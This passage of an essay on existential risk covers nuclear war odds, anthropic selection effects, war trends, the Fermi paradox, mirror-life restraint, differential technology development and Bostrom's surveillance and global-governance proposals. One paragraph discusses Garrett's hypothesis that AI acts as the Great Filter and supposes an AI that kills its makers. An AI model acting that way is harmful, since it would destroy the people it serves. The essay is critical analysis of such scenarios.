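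They think human causes are now the greater danger, though they have much less evidence about these. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, his lower figure would imply a risk of one in 3,000 for 1962, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. But Kennedy's odds were a personal judgement, the one in a thousand is only an assumption, and 1962 was an exceptional year.

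### Eighty years without nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The table shows how likely 80 years without such use would be at different levels of yearly risk, and what each level would mean for the next century if it stayed the same.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
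| 0.05% (one in 2,000) | 96% | 5% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 2% (one in 50) | 20% | 87% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

Most of the central estimates described earlier put the chance of nuclear war between one in 2,000 and one in 50 a year. Eighty years without nuclear war are about five times as likely at the lowest of these figures as at the highest. This record is therefore evidence for a lower figure, but someone with good reasons to believe the one in 50 estimate could still reasonably hold it.

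If we reject any level of risk that would have given people less than a one in ten chance of surviving this long, 80 years of survival rules out only risks above about 2.8 per cent a year. Ruling out a risk of 0.1 per cent a year would take about 2,300 years of survival. For a technology that has existed for ten years, the method rules out only risks above about 21 per cent a year, so it is almost useless for the newest dangers.

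The risk has surely not been constant either, so the calculation limits only its average over the whole period. A bad crisis could be far more dangerous than an average year. False alarms and other near misses provide some extra information, but historians disagree about how close these came to causing war.

### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

People can find traces only of disasters that their ancestors survived. The resulting bias is called an *observation selection effect*. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that it makes some natural disasters look rarer than they are.

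In their example, there is a 50 per cent chance of an enormous volcanic eruption during a million years of human evolution, and humans have only a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such planets, about 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on about 50 of those. People would also live on the 500 planets that had no eruption, so only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or about 9 per cent, would have an eruption in their past. Scientists who took 9 per cent as the chance of an eruption would underestimate the true chance by a factor of 5.5.

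The bias gets worse as the disaster gets deadlier. If a type of event always kills everyone, no one will find one in their own past, however common such events are. Ćirković and colleagues think the effect matters for asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and extreme solar flares, to the extent that scientists estimate their frequency from traces on Earth. Other evidence can help. For example, astronomers can count nearby asteroids through telescopes.

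The effect is much weaker for wars that leave survivors. If the chance of survival in the example were 90 per cent instead of 10, scientists would underestimate the frequency of eruptions by only about 5 per cent. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, though another research team expects less severe effects. Even if the worse estimate is right, about three billion people would survive and know about the war. The selection effect is therefore a poor reason to distrust the record of 80 years without nuclear war, but it matters when people use their survival to estimate the risk of extinction.

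Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this bias undermines their limit on the extinction rate. They first assumed that early humans gained the ability to study their past through a chance event that could happen at any time. If extinction were common, the few species that survived long enough to gain this ability would mostly have gained it early, and would have a short history. Humans have a long one, so high extinction rates remain unlikely. In this model, the bias changes the limit by less than a factor of two.

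The bias would be severe if a species always needed nearly 200,000 years to develop science, because every species that developed it would look back on a long history of survival, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a fixed timetable is implausible. Artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so development could presumably have been faster.

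### Whether there is any bias to correct

Some critics, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), argue that the historical record does not have the supposed bias. One argument is that survival is itself evidence that deadly events are rare, which offsets the fact that survivors cannot see the worst ones.

Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous planets, each with a 50 per cent chance of an eruption, and 1,000 safer ones, each with a 10 per cent chance. Scientists on one planet find no trace of an eruption. People are alive and have a clean record on 500 of the dangerous planets and 900 of the safer ones, so the chance that the scientists live on a dangerous planet is 500 in 1,400, or 36 per cent. They would get the same answer if eruptions never killed anyone.

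The scientists could instead take their own survival for granted and consider only how likely survivors are to have a clean record. If eruptions kill everyone nine times out of ten, 91 per cent of survivors on dangerous planets have a clean record, as do 99 per cent of those on safer planets. A clean record then lowers the chance that their planet is dangerous only from 50 to 48 per cent. So the dispute is about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. The online essay *against anthropic shadow* concludes that simply counting past events is probably acceptable, but warns of a high chance of having missed something.

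The dispute matters less for dangers that began after there were already people to observe them. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* gives an example in which the hidden risk of nuclear extinction was either high, with a 1 per cent chance of surviving the Cold War, or low, with a 90 per cent chance. Someone who at first thought these equally likely, and then found themselves alive after the Cold War, should put the chance that the risk was high at only 1.1 per cent. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (the "SSA" of the title), people reason as if they were randomly chosen from all the observers who exist. If the Cold War had killed everyone, there would still have been observers before it but none after it, so being alive afterwards is evidence that the risk was low.

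### Whether war is in decline

Wars usually leave survivors who can record the deaths, so there is much more evidence about them. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Steven Pinker argues that violence has declined over the long run. He estimates that violence caused about 15 per cent of deaths at a group of prehistoric sites, whereas wars, massacres and man-made famines caused about 3 per cent of deaths in the twentieth century. Great powers have not fought each other directly since the Korean War. By Pinker's figures, the annual death rate from war fell from almost 300 per 100,000 people during the Second World War to less than one per 100,000 early this century.

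The argument from growing power would be weaker if people had become more peaceful as their weapons became deadlier. *Búsqueda de señales de actividad tecnológica en la galaxia* (Lemarchand, 2010) describes an index of the largest number of people a weapon could kill in an hour. The index rose about 60 million-fold in a century, and actual deaths have not risen in proportion. But a low death rate in most years does not rule out a war that kills more people than all other wars combined.

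Wars vary so much in size that a few account for most of the deaths. A long quiet period may therefore mean only that the next enormous war has not happened yet. In a 2016 paper, the statistician Pasquale Cirillo and the writer Nassim Taleb examined more than 500 conflicts from the last 2,000 years. They estimated that the true average number of deaths per conflict was considerably higher than the recorded average, because the record probably contains too few of the largest wars. Conflicts that killed at least 10 million people had been more than a century apart on average, so seven decades without one proved little. They found no trend in the intervals between large conflicts.

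In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He compared the record with a model in which the frequency of wars and the spread of their sizes stay constant. Of the largest quarter, 19 began in the 117 years up to 1939 and only five in the next 64. If such wars were equally likely throughout, the later period would have had eight or nine on average, and the chance of five or fewer would be about 15 per cent. If the earlier rate had continued, that chance would be about 5 per cent. Clauset concluded that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be a statistically significant trend.

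Pinker could still be right, because evidence too weak to establish a change may also be too weak to rule one out. In 2020, Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård analysed the same wars with a method that used the size of every war, and found some evidence of a change for the better after the Second World War. Pinker can also point to reasons for a change, such as trade and wider moral concern, that a list of wars and deaths leaves out. But it would be rash to treat the long peace as proof that people have learned to handle their weapons.

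Using these data to predict the end of the world would be equally rash. If nothing about war changed, Clauset's model gave a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, with a 90 per cent range from 383 to 11,489 years. Lemarchand claims that a similar pattern allows for a war within the next few hundred years that kills everyone. The largest war in Clauset's data, the Second World War, had about 17 million battle deaths. Nobody knows whether the pattern holds for a war 60 times as large, let alone one that leaves no survivors.

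### Where is everybody?

At lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why people saw no sign of other civilizations if they existed. The Galaxy has about 100 billion stars, many far older than the Sun, so other civilizations would have had plenty of time to reach Earth or send signals. This puzzle became known as the *Fermi paradox*.

In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake wrote down a formula for the number of civilizations in the Galaxy that people might detect. Prantzos (2020), in *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox*, shortens it to three factors:

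N = R × f × L

R is the number of habitable planets that form each year, f is the fraction of them that produce a technological civilization, and L is how many years such a civilization lasts. Prantzos takes R to be about 0.1. If every habitable planet produced a civilization and each lasted 10,000 years, then N, the number of civilizations existing at any time, would be about 1,000. N can be less than one. If civilizations lasted two million years but one appeared only every ten million years, N would be 0.2, and each civilization would probably be the only one during its lifetime.

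A small L, the average lifetime of technological civilizations, would explain the silence. The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner argued in 1961 that the technological stage is probably brief. He guessed that 65 per cent of civilizations destroy themselves, typically within about a century, and that the rest degenerate or lose interest in technology after thousands of years. These guesses gave an average lifetime of about 6,500 years, nearly all of it contributed by the minority that do not destroy themselves.

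In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson used the term *Great Filter* for whatever prevents dead matter from developing into a civilization that spreads visibly through space. The many steps on the way include the origin of life, complex cells, intelligence and space travel, and at least one must be extremely unlikely. If the unlikely step is the origin of life, humanity is already past it. If it lies between the present human stage and the settlement of other stars, humanity will probably fail too. Bostrom hopes that nobody finds life on Mars, because if life had begun independently on two neighbouring planets, its origin would probably be easy and the filter would be more likely to lie ahead.

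### Two proposals for a filter in the future

Sotos claims that the many possible attackers in his model could be the filter. If a million people could each end civilization, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any year, the median lifetime of a civilization would be about 700 years. After 56,000 years, only one civilization in 10²⁴ would remain. The visible universe has about 10²⁴ stars, so this would be enough to explain the silence even if every star had once had a civilization.

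But the model gives this result only if the danger stays the same through 80 median lifetimes. If one civilization in a thousand found a permanent defence, at least that many would survive, which is too many for a filter of that strength. Sotos replies that there may be very many possible biological attacks, each needing its own defence. If there were a million and each took a year to counter, the danger would last a million years. Even if that is right, the filter has to work on practically every civilization, including any with much better institutions than ours.

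In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett proposes that AI is this filter. He thinks superintelligence may arrive within decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take centuries. A civilization would therefore face the danger while it still lived on one planet, and would last only 100 to 200 years after it began to communicate. If a tenth of habitable planets produce a civilization, as Garrett assumes, there would be only one or two communicating civilizations in the Galaxy at a time, which fits the lack of signals.

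Garrett assumes how long civilizations last, and the lack of signals does not confirm his figures. He concedes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude below the optimistic one he uses for f. If f were one in 10,000, civilizations could last 100,000 years and there would still be only about one at a time. Also, an AI that killed its makers and survived them would not explain the silence, since machines, as Garrett himself says, would be especially well suited to exploring space. His explanation works only if the machines perish with their makers, stay at home or remain hidden.

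The formula cannot settle the matter because it is one equation with two unknowns, f and L. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *A Statistical Estimation of the Occurrence of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, simulated the history of the Galaxy and found that the probability of self-annihilation affected the amount of intelligent life more than the other two factors they varied. But they had to choose that probability themselves, so their simulation does not estimate it. Gertz (2021), in *The Drake Equation at 60*, concludes that the number of civilizations cannot be found from such a formula, only by searching.

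Lemarchand estimated in 2010 that 50 years of searching for signals had covered about one part in 10¹⁴ of the possible combinations of direction, frequency, signal strength and other variables. The lack of signals is therefore weak evidence that the Galaxy is empty. The limited search weakens Hanson's argument less, because a civilization that had settled most of the Galaxy would be harder to miss.

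### Dissolving the paradox

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that an empty galaxy should not be surprising. Earlier writers usually chose one plausible number for each factor in the Drake equation and multiplied them, which hid how uncertain the numbers were.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord imagine that a star produces a civilization only if nine things happen, each with a probability that is equally likely to be anything from zero to 0.2. If one uses the average, 0.1, for all nine, the chance per star is one in a billion, so 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations, and the chance of an empty galaxy seems practically zero. But if one draws the nine probabilities at random many times, the galaxy is empty in about 21 per cent of cases, because a few very low values can outweigh all the others.

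The real uncertainty is much greater, especially about how often life begins. Nobody knows the chemical steps, and plausible estimates of their probability differ by many orders of magnitude. Life did begin on Earth, but this is weak evidence of how easily it begins, because any observers would find themselves on a planet where it had happened. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord allowed for this uncertainty and for the lack of visible aliens, and put the chance that humans are alone in the Galaxy at between 53 and 99.6 per cent, depending on how much the searches so far have ruled out. These figures depend on their judgements about biology, but anyone who is very unsure how life began should think there is a substantial chance that we are alone in the Galaxy.

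If life may be rare, the silence of space is little evidence that civilizations destroy themselves. Suppose someone sees a 50 per cent chance that life is so rare that the Galaxy would be silent anyway, and an independent 10 per cent chance that all civilizations soon destroy themselves. Suppose also that they would expect to see aliens if neither were true. Finding none should raise their estimate of the chance of self-destruction from 10 per cent to about 18 per cent. If they were already 90 per cent sure that life was that rare, it should rise only to about 11 per cent. Only someone certain that life is common would have to conclude that all civilizations soon destroy themselves.

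Even this applies only to a danger that almost no civilization escapes. If 1,000 civilizations had arisen and 90 per cent had destroyed themselves, 100 would remain, and one of them might well be visible. The silence therefore gives us little help in telling whether humanity's chance of destroying itself is 10 per cent or 90 per cent.

Katja Grace made a more pessimistic argument in 2010 by applying the *self-indication assumption* to the Great Filter. Under this assumption, people should think a world more likely if it contains more observers in their position. That favours worlds where many civilizations reach the present human stage, and if many get this far but none spreads through space, the filter probably lies ahead. Some critics of the anthropic shadow use the same assumption to argue, more reassuringly, that humanity's record of survival is not misleading. But the assumption also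 favours a universe with trillions of times more people over a smaller one, even without any astronomical evidence, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

The remains of dead civilizations would be more direct evidence. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley-James, 2015) works out what astronomers might see. The flash from all the nuclear weapons on Earth would be far too faint to detect from another star. Fallout might make a planet's upper atmosphere glow green, which a future telescope could perhaps detect. But the glow would fade after several years, so astronomers would have to be watching the right planet at the right time.

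## Ways to reduce the danger by steering technology and changing institutions

People can look for ways to make a catastrophe less likely even if they disagree about how likely it is. Bostrom lists four ways civilization could survive a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, stopping individuals before they attack, and building institutions that can make states cooperate. He expects little from changing motives, because a few remaining attackers may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The other three address different dangers, and each could create new ones.

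### Giving up particular technologies

Bostrom counts ideas and ways of organizing people as technology, so giving up all technological development would mean ending nearly all invention everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic. If it succeeded, the result would be permanent stagnation, which he considers an existential catastrophe in itself.

He is more favourable to giving up particular lines of research, such as laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium. Cheaper enrichment might slightly lower the price of nuclear power, but it would also make bombs easier to build, and he doubts the benefit could outweigh the danger. A ban might mostly restrain companies that want to fuel reactors, but a government that ignored it to build a bomb in secret would have to work without the suppliers, published results and trained engineers that a commercial industry would have produced.

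Scientists sometimes defend risky work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. Bostrom replies that if their work didn't make the discovery happen sooner, it would be a waste of time and money, and if it does, it brings the danger closer.

Mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of natural biological molecules, is a current test of whether scientists can give up a line of research before it causes harm. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that 38 scientists warned of the dangers. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, they published the warning in the journal *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. Immune systems and enzymes recognize molecules by their shape, so immune systems might fail to detect a mirror bacterium and enzymes might fail to break it down. The bacterium would find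 less usable food, but the scientists feared that it could still spread and cause severe infections. Several of them had once hoped to create mirror organisms, and one, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, gave up her project to build a mirror cell.

Some scientists have called for a moratorium on creating mirror life, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. They did not ask to end work on individual mirror molecules, which last longer in the body than ordinary ones and could make useful drugs. Other researchers doubt that it is wise to raise alarms so long before anyone has shown that mirror life is possible (Congressional Research Service, 2025). kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British science advisers said a mirror bacterium might evade immune systems but also find it harder to infect ordinary cells. It also reports that advisers to the UN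 Secretary-General warned in 2026 of potentially catastrophic results.

The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for the research it considers most dangerous. The policy mainly covers gain-of-function (GOF) research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, but a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, according to Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the prohibition also covers federally funded work abroad, and that institutions that break the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. Companies and foreign governments could still do the prohibited research with their own money.

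The research institute RAND wants to prevent anyone in the world from creating the first mirror organism. According to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND argues that people cannot learn from the first accident, because by then it may be impossible to contain the organism. It also argues that secrecy would not work, since the materials and skills are available worldwide, and that a pact among allies that left out China might start the race it was meant to prevent. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor.

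Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* claims that the scientists' warning halted progress towards mirror life, but Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, writes that preventing it is proving harder than one might think. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, puts its possible creation ten to 30 years away, so it is too early to say that restraint has worked. Mirror life is also unusually easy to give up, because hardly anyone would lose money by stopping and people can have most of the medical benefits without making a living organism. Giving up a technology that already earns billions or wins wars would be much harder.

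### Getting the protection first

Bostrom's principle of *differential technological development* is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This could help even if people will eventually invent everything possible, because the order of the inventions would still matter. Nielsen points out that intercontinental missiles would pose a different danger if people had developed an effective missile shield before many countries had the missiles.

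Suppose a new weapon brings a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each month until people have a defence. If the defence comes three years after the weapon, the total risk is about 30 per cent. If it comes two years after, the risk is about 21 per cent, whether people shortened the gap by delaying the weapon or by speeding up the defence. But the defence has to be in use by then, not just invented. A vaccine takes time to make and distribute, while a weapon may need only one user.

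The principle does not help if nobody ever develops an adequate defence. Bostrom allows that destruction might keep its advantage over defence even after people have invented nearly everything they can. Nielsen's extreme example is a cheap recipe for making a large black hole on the Earth's surface. He thinks such a recipe is implausible, but if one existed, the only protection would probably be to suppress the research leading to it.

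It is often hard to tell in advance which research is dangerous. Nielsen mentions scientists who accidentally made mousepox, a disease of mice, far deadlier. The Australian researchers were looking for a way to make mice infertile, so a committee reading their proposal would have seen a pest-control project. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the general problem that people can still change a technology's course while it is new, but by the time they know what it will do, too many people depend on it.

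Misjudging which projects are dangerous can cancel much of the benefit of slowing them. Suppose regulators review ten dangerous projects and 500 protective ones, and classify 80 per cent of each kind correctly. They will slow eight dangerous projects, but also 100 protective ones. Slowing all of these may still be worthwhile if one dangerous project could kill a billion people, but not if the 100 protective projects include the defence against the two dangerous ones that regulators missed. The case for slowing research is therefore strongest where the danger is unusually easy to recognize, as with biological weapons.

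Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, focuses mainly on speeding up defence. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he called his approach "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants more work on protection against physical attack, disease, hacking and false information. He argues that where defence is easy, people can protect themselves without a powerful ruler, so this kind of progress would make them freer as well as safer.

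That combination is attractive, and regulators would have less to do because nothing has to be banned. But people would still have to judge what counts as defensive. Encryption, for example, protects both dissidents and people planning an attack from the police. In a follow-up in January 2025, Buterin went beyond defence and suggested that governments might need the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI became too dangerous.

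### When defence keeps up with attack

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that in some kinds of conflict, increased investment by both attackers and defenders favours attackers at first and defenders later.

One example is finding flaws in software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance p of finding any one of them. Defenders repair the flaws they find, so attackers can use only the flaws they find that defenders miss. If the two sides search independently, the average number of such flaws is 100 × p × (1 − p).

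| Chance p of finding each flaw | Flaws attackers can use, on average | Chance that they can use at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | practically 100% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Attackers do best when both sides find half the flaws. Beyond that point, more investment on both sides helps the defenders. But if a single usable flaw is enough to cause a catastrophe, defenders have to find nearly every flaw before they are reasonably safe. The period of greatest danger may also be long, and people may stop investing before it ends.

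Biology may not follow this pattern, because nobody can repair millions of human bodies with one update, as a company can with computers. Some defences do work against many diseases at once, although Sotos's argument assumes that every engineered disease would need its own. Ewan Eadie and colleagues (2022) tested lamps that emit far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs and seems to do little harm to skin and eyes. They released bacteria into a room-sized chamber whose ventilation replaced the air three times an hour. Five lamps reduced live bacteria in the air by 98.4 per cent, as much as another 184 air changes an hour would have.

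Germicidal ultraviolet lamps can kill a germ that nobody has identified, so they should work on new germs and probably on mirror bacteria. Protecting people in ordinary life is harder. Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) put the lamps in the shared areas of Australian care homes and recorded somewhat fewer respiratory infections, but the difference in their main comparison could have been due to chance. Residents could still catch diseases in rooms without lamps, and the lamps would not protect crops or forests.

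### Stopping attackers before they act

If a cheap weapon has no adequate defence, people have to stop anyone who tries to use it. Threatening punishment would not deter the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, so Bostrom considers what it would take to catch them while they were still preparing. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a name he intends to sound Orwellian. The tag's cameras and microphones send everything they record to computers, which look for suspicious activity. If the computers find any, an officer watches the recording and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police.

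He writes that if this cost about $140 a year per person, it could cover everyone for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. When he published the claim in 2019, it was true only if GDP was adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries. Covering 7.7 billion people would have cost about $1.08 trillion. That was 0.8 per cent of adjusted GDP, which was about $135 trillion, but 1.2 per cent of GDP at market exchange rates, which was roughly $88 trillion. By 2026, with more people but a larger economy, the cost would be just under 1 per cent even at exchange rates.

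The unadjusted figure is better for cameras and computers, which cost much the same everywhere, and the adjusted one is better for the wages of local officers. Bostrom only supposes that the price falls to $140 and says what would follow. He does not estimate what the system would cost today. He adds that it might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

Accuracy may be a bigger problem than cost. Suppose 8,000 of the world's eight billion people are planning an attack, and the computers flag 99 per cent of them but also one in 1,000 of everybody else. They would flag about 7,900 plotters and eight million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for each plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few cities, the public might accept imprisoning 100 innocent people for every plotter. To meet even that standard without further checks, the computers could flag no more than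 one innocent person in 10,000.

They would also miss 80 of the 8,000 plotters. If one successful attack were enough to devastate civilization, even a system that missed only one plotter in 11,500 would have just an even chance of stopping them all. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, since officers could quickly clear most of the innocent people. The computers would also have many chances to catch a plotter who needed weeks to prepare, but few if the weapon took only an afternoon to build.

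Surveillance on this scale targets individuals and small groups. Bostrom thinks it would be unnecessary for a harm like global warming, where governments can find the polluters and penalize them afterwards. It might make war between states worse, because governments with firm control of their populations have fought the bloodiest wars. It also would not have corrected the error in the Castle Bravo calculation, since the scientists had done nothing suspicious.

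Bostrom also argues that a government could not build such a system in the days between the publication of a deadly recipe and its first use. It might instead build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", which carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate the system.

### Making states cooperate

Policing within each country does not help when governments are the danger. Two states that each fear a first strike by the other need a way to disarm together and check that neither is cheating. Bostrom argues that effective global governance would provide this. An international body could ban the weapons and send inspectors, or keep its own arsenal to deter countries from rebuilding theirs. It could also make every country do its share to reduce a common harm.

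In the most extreme case, Bostrom thinks it would have to make countries watch their own citizens. If one attacker anywhere could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that refused to monitor people because its constitution protected their privacy would endanger everybody. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

Shared fear has not been enough to create such institutions. By his estimate, the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Both sides accepted that the danger was real, and scrapping most of the weapons would have saved money as well as reduced the risk, but after decades of effort they had disarmed only partly.

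Treaties on narrower matters have a mixed record. The best-known success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Every country has joined it, and they have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls. It restricted trade with countries that stayed outside and helped poorer ones pay for substitutes. In 2018 scientists noticed that the level of a banned gas in the atmosphere was falling too slowly because somebody had begun producing it again. They traced much of the new production to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

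The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, had no system of inspection. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

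Scientists could detect cheating on the ozone treaty from a distance because it changed the air everywhere, whereas a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. A government also loses little by giving up a coolant once there is a substitute, but it could lose a war if it gives up a weapon that an enemy may be keeping. Treaties are therefore least reliable where the fear of rivals is greatest, unless inspectors can go almost anywhere, which is the reason for wanting an institution strong enough to send them.

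### Flawed people in charge of the remedy

The people who ran these institutions would have the same failings as everyone else. If people are too partial and short-sighted to handle powerful weapons safely, they may be no better at running a system for monitoring everyone alive. Such a system would be one of the most powerful technologies ever built. It could also attract the people who most want power over others, who would need to gain control of it only once.

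Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government would be a single point of failure. If an interest group or a pernicious ideology captured it, nobody outside would be left to show a better way. If the resulting tyranny never ended, it would be an existential catastrophe, the kind of outcome the government was meant to prevent.

The economist Bryan Caplan set out this danger in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Totalitarian rule loosened in the Soviet Union after Stalin and in China after Mao because the new leaders had lost some of their predecessors' zeal. Freer and richer countries also weakened totalitarian rule, because people could compare their own country with them. A world government would remove that comparison, and new technology might help leaders live longer or choose loyal successors.

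Caplan guessed at a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent, or 250 times as high, if it fell to one.

Whether that would be a bad trade depends on how much danger it would remove. Toby Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, or about 17 per cent. If the danger were confined to that century, accepting Caplan's 25 per cent risk to remove it would make things worse. If the risk stayed at one in six every century, the total over 1,000 years would be 84 per cent, and 25 per cent would look much better, provided the world government worked. Both figures are personal judgements, so the comparison cannot settle the question, but it gives people who expect the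 danger to pass a strong reason to avoid permanent remedies.

Bostrom replies that a surveillance system could show officials only the information they need and require several independent bodies to agree before anyone used it. Constitutions have long worked on a similar principle, by setting ambitious people to restrain one another. Bostrom also argues that building such a system carefully in calm times might keep frightened governments from rushing into a worse one after an attack.

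These replies support building such a system cautiously more than they support building it at all. Separate bodies can protect people only while they act independently, and an emergency gives them all the same reason to agree. Bostrom concedes that even a well-run system might inspire other governments to copy the cameras without the safeguards. He claims that the chance of a black ball is one reason for stronger policing and global governance, but he leaves open whether the reasons against them are stronger, and he does not recommend the Panopticon overall.

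Global governance also does not require a single world government. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but has no army and cannot tax anyone, so a tyrant who took control of it would gain little. The same limits make it weak, and it could not stop North Korea from expelling its inspectors and building a bomb.

### Whether open societies protect people better

The physicist David Deutsch thinks people are safest when they learn quickly. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that every failure to prevent a disaster comes from not knowing enough, and that societies which tried to stay the same perished from problems they had not learned to solve. Nobody can foresee which knowledge will be needed, so holding back research may leave people without the cure for the next plague. He also expects open societies to stay ahead of their enemies, because people who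 welcome criticism find their mistakes sooner. Aum Shinrikyo's failure to notice that its anthrax was harmless fits this view.

Another reason those who share this view distrust central control is that companies, universities and governments can correct one another's mistakes when each decides for itself what to develop. If a world authority banned the wrong research, nobody would be free to show that the ban was a mistake. Governments already subsidize farming and fossil fuels in harmful ways because small groups benefit. A world government could spread the cost of such subsidies over eight billion people, so few would have reason to complain.

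These are good reasons to doubt that a government able to reduce the danger would do so. But the same independence that lets people correct a ruler's mistake also lets any one of them make a mistake that harms everybody, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. People can correct a mistake only if some of them survive it and have enough time. Knowing more than an enemy overall is not enough protection either, if the enemy needs only one recipe to cause a catastrophe.

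So the disagreement is largely about technologies that neither side can examine because nobody has invented them yet. If every dangerous technology has an affordable defence that open societies can find in time, surveillance and world government would bring great risks for little benefit. But if even one cheap weapon has no such defence, someone willing to use it would eventually obtain it in an open society.

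Some measures make sense on either view. Bostrom suggests that governments could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. He also favours better protection for whistle-blowers and more money for tracking outbreaks and filtering air. None of these requires watching everybody or creating a world government, and people could reverse them if they turned out badly. He warns that they would protect against only some of the dangers, perhaps only for a time.
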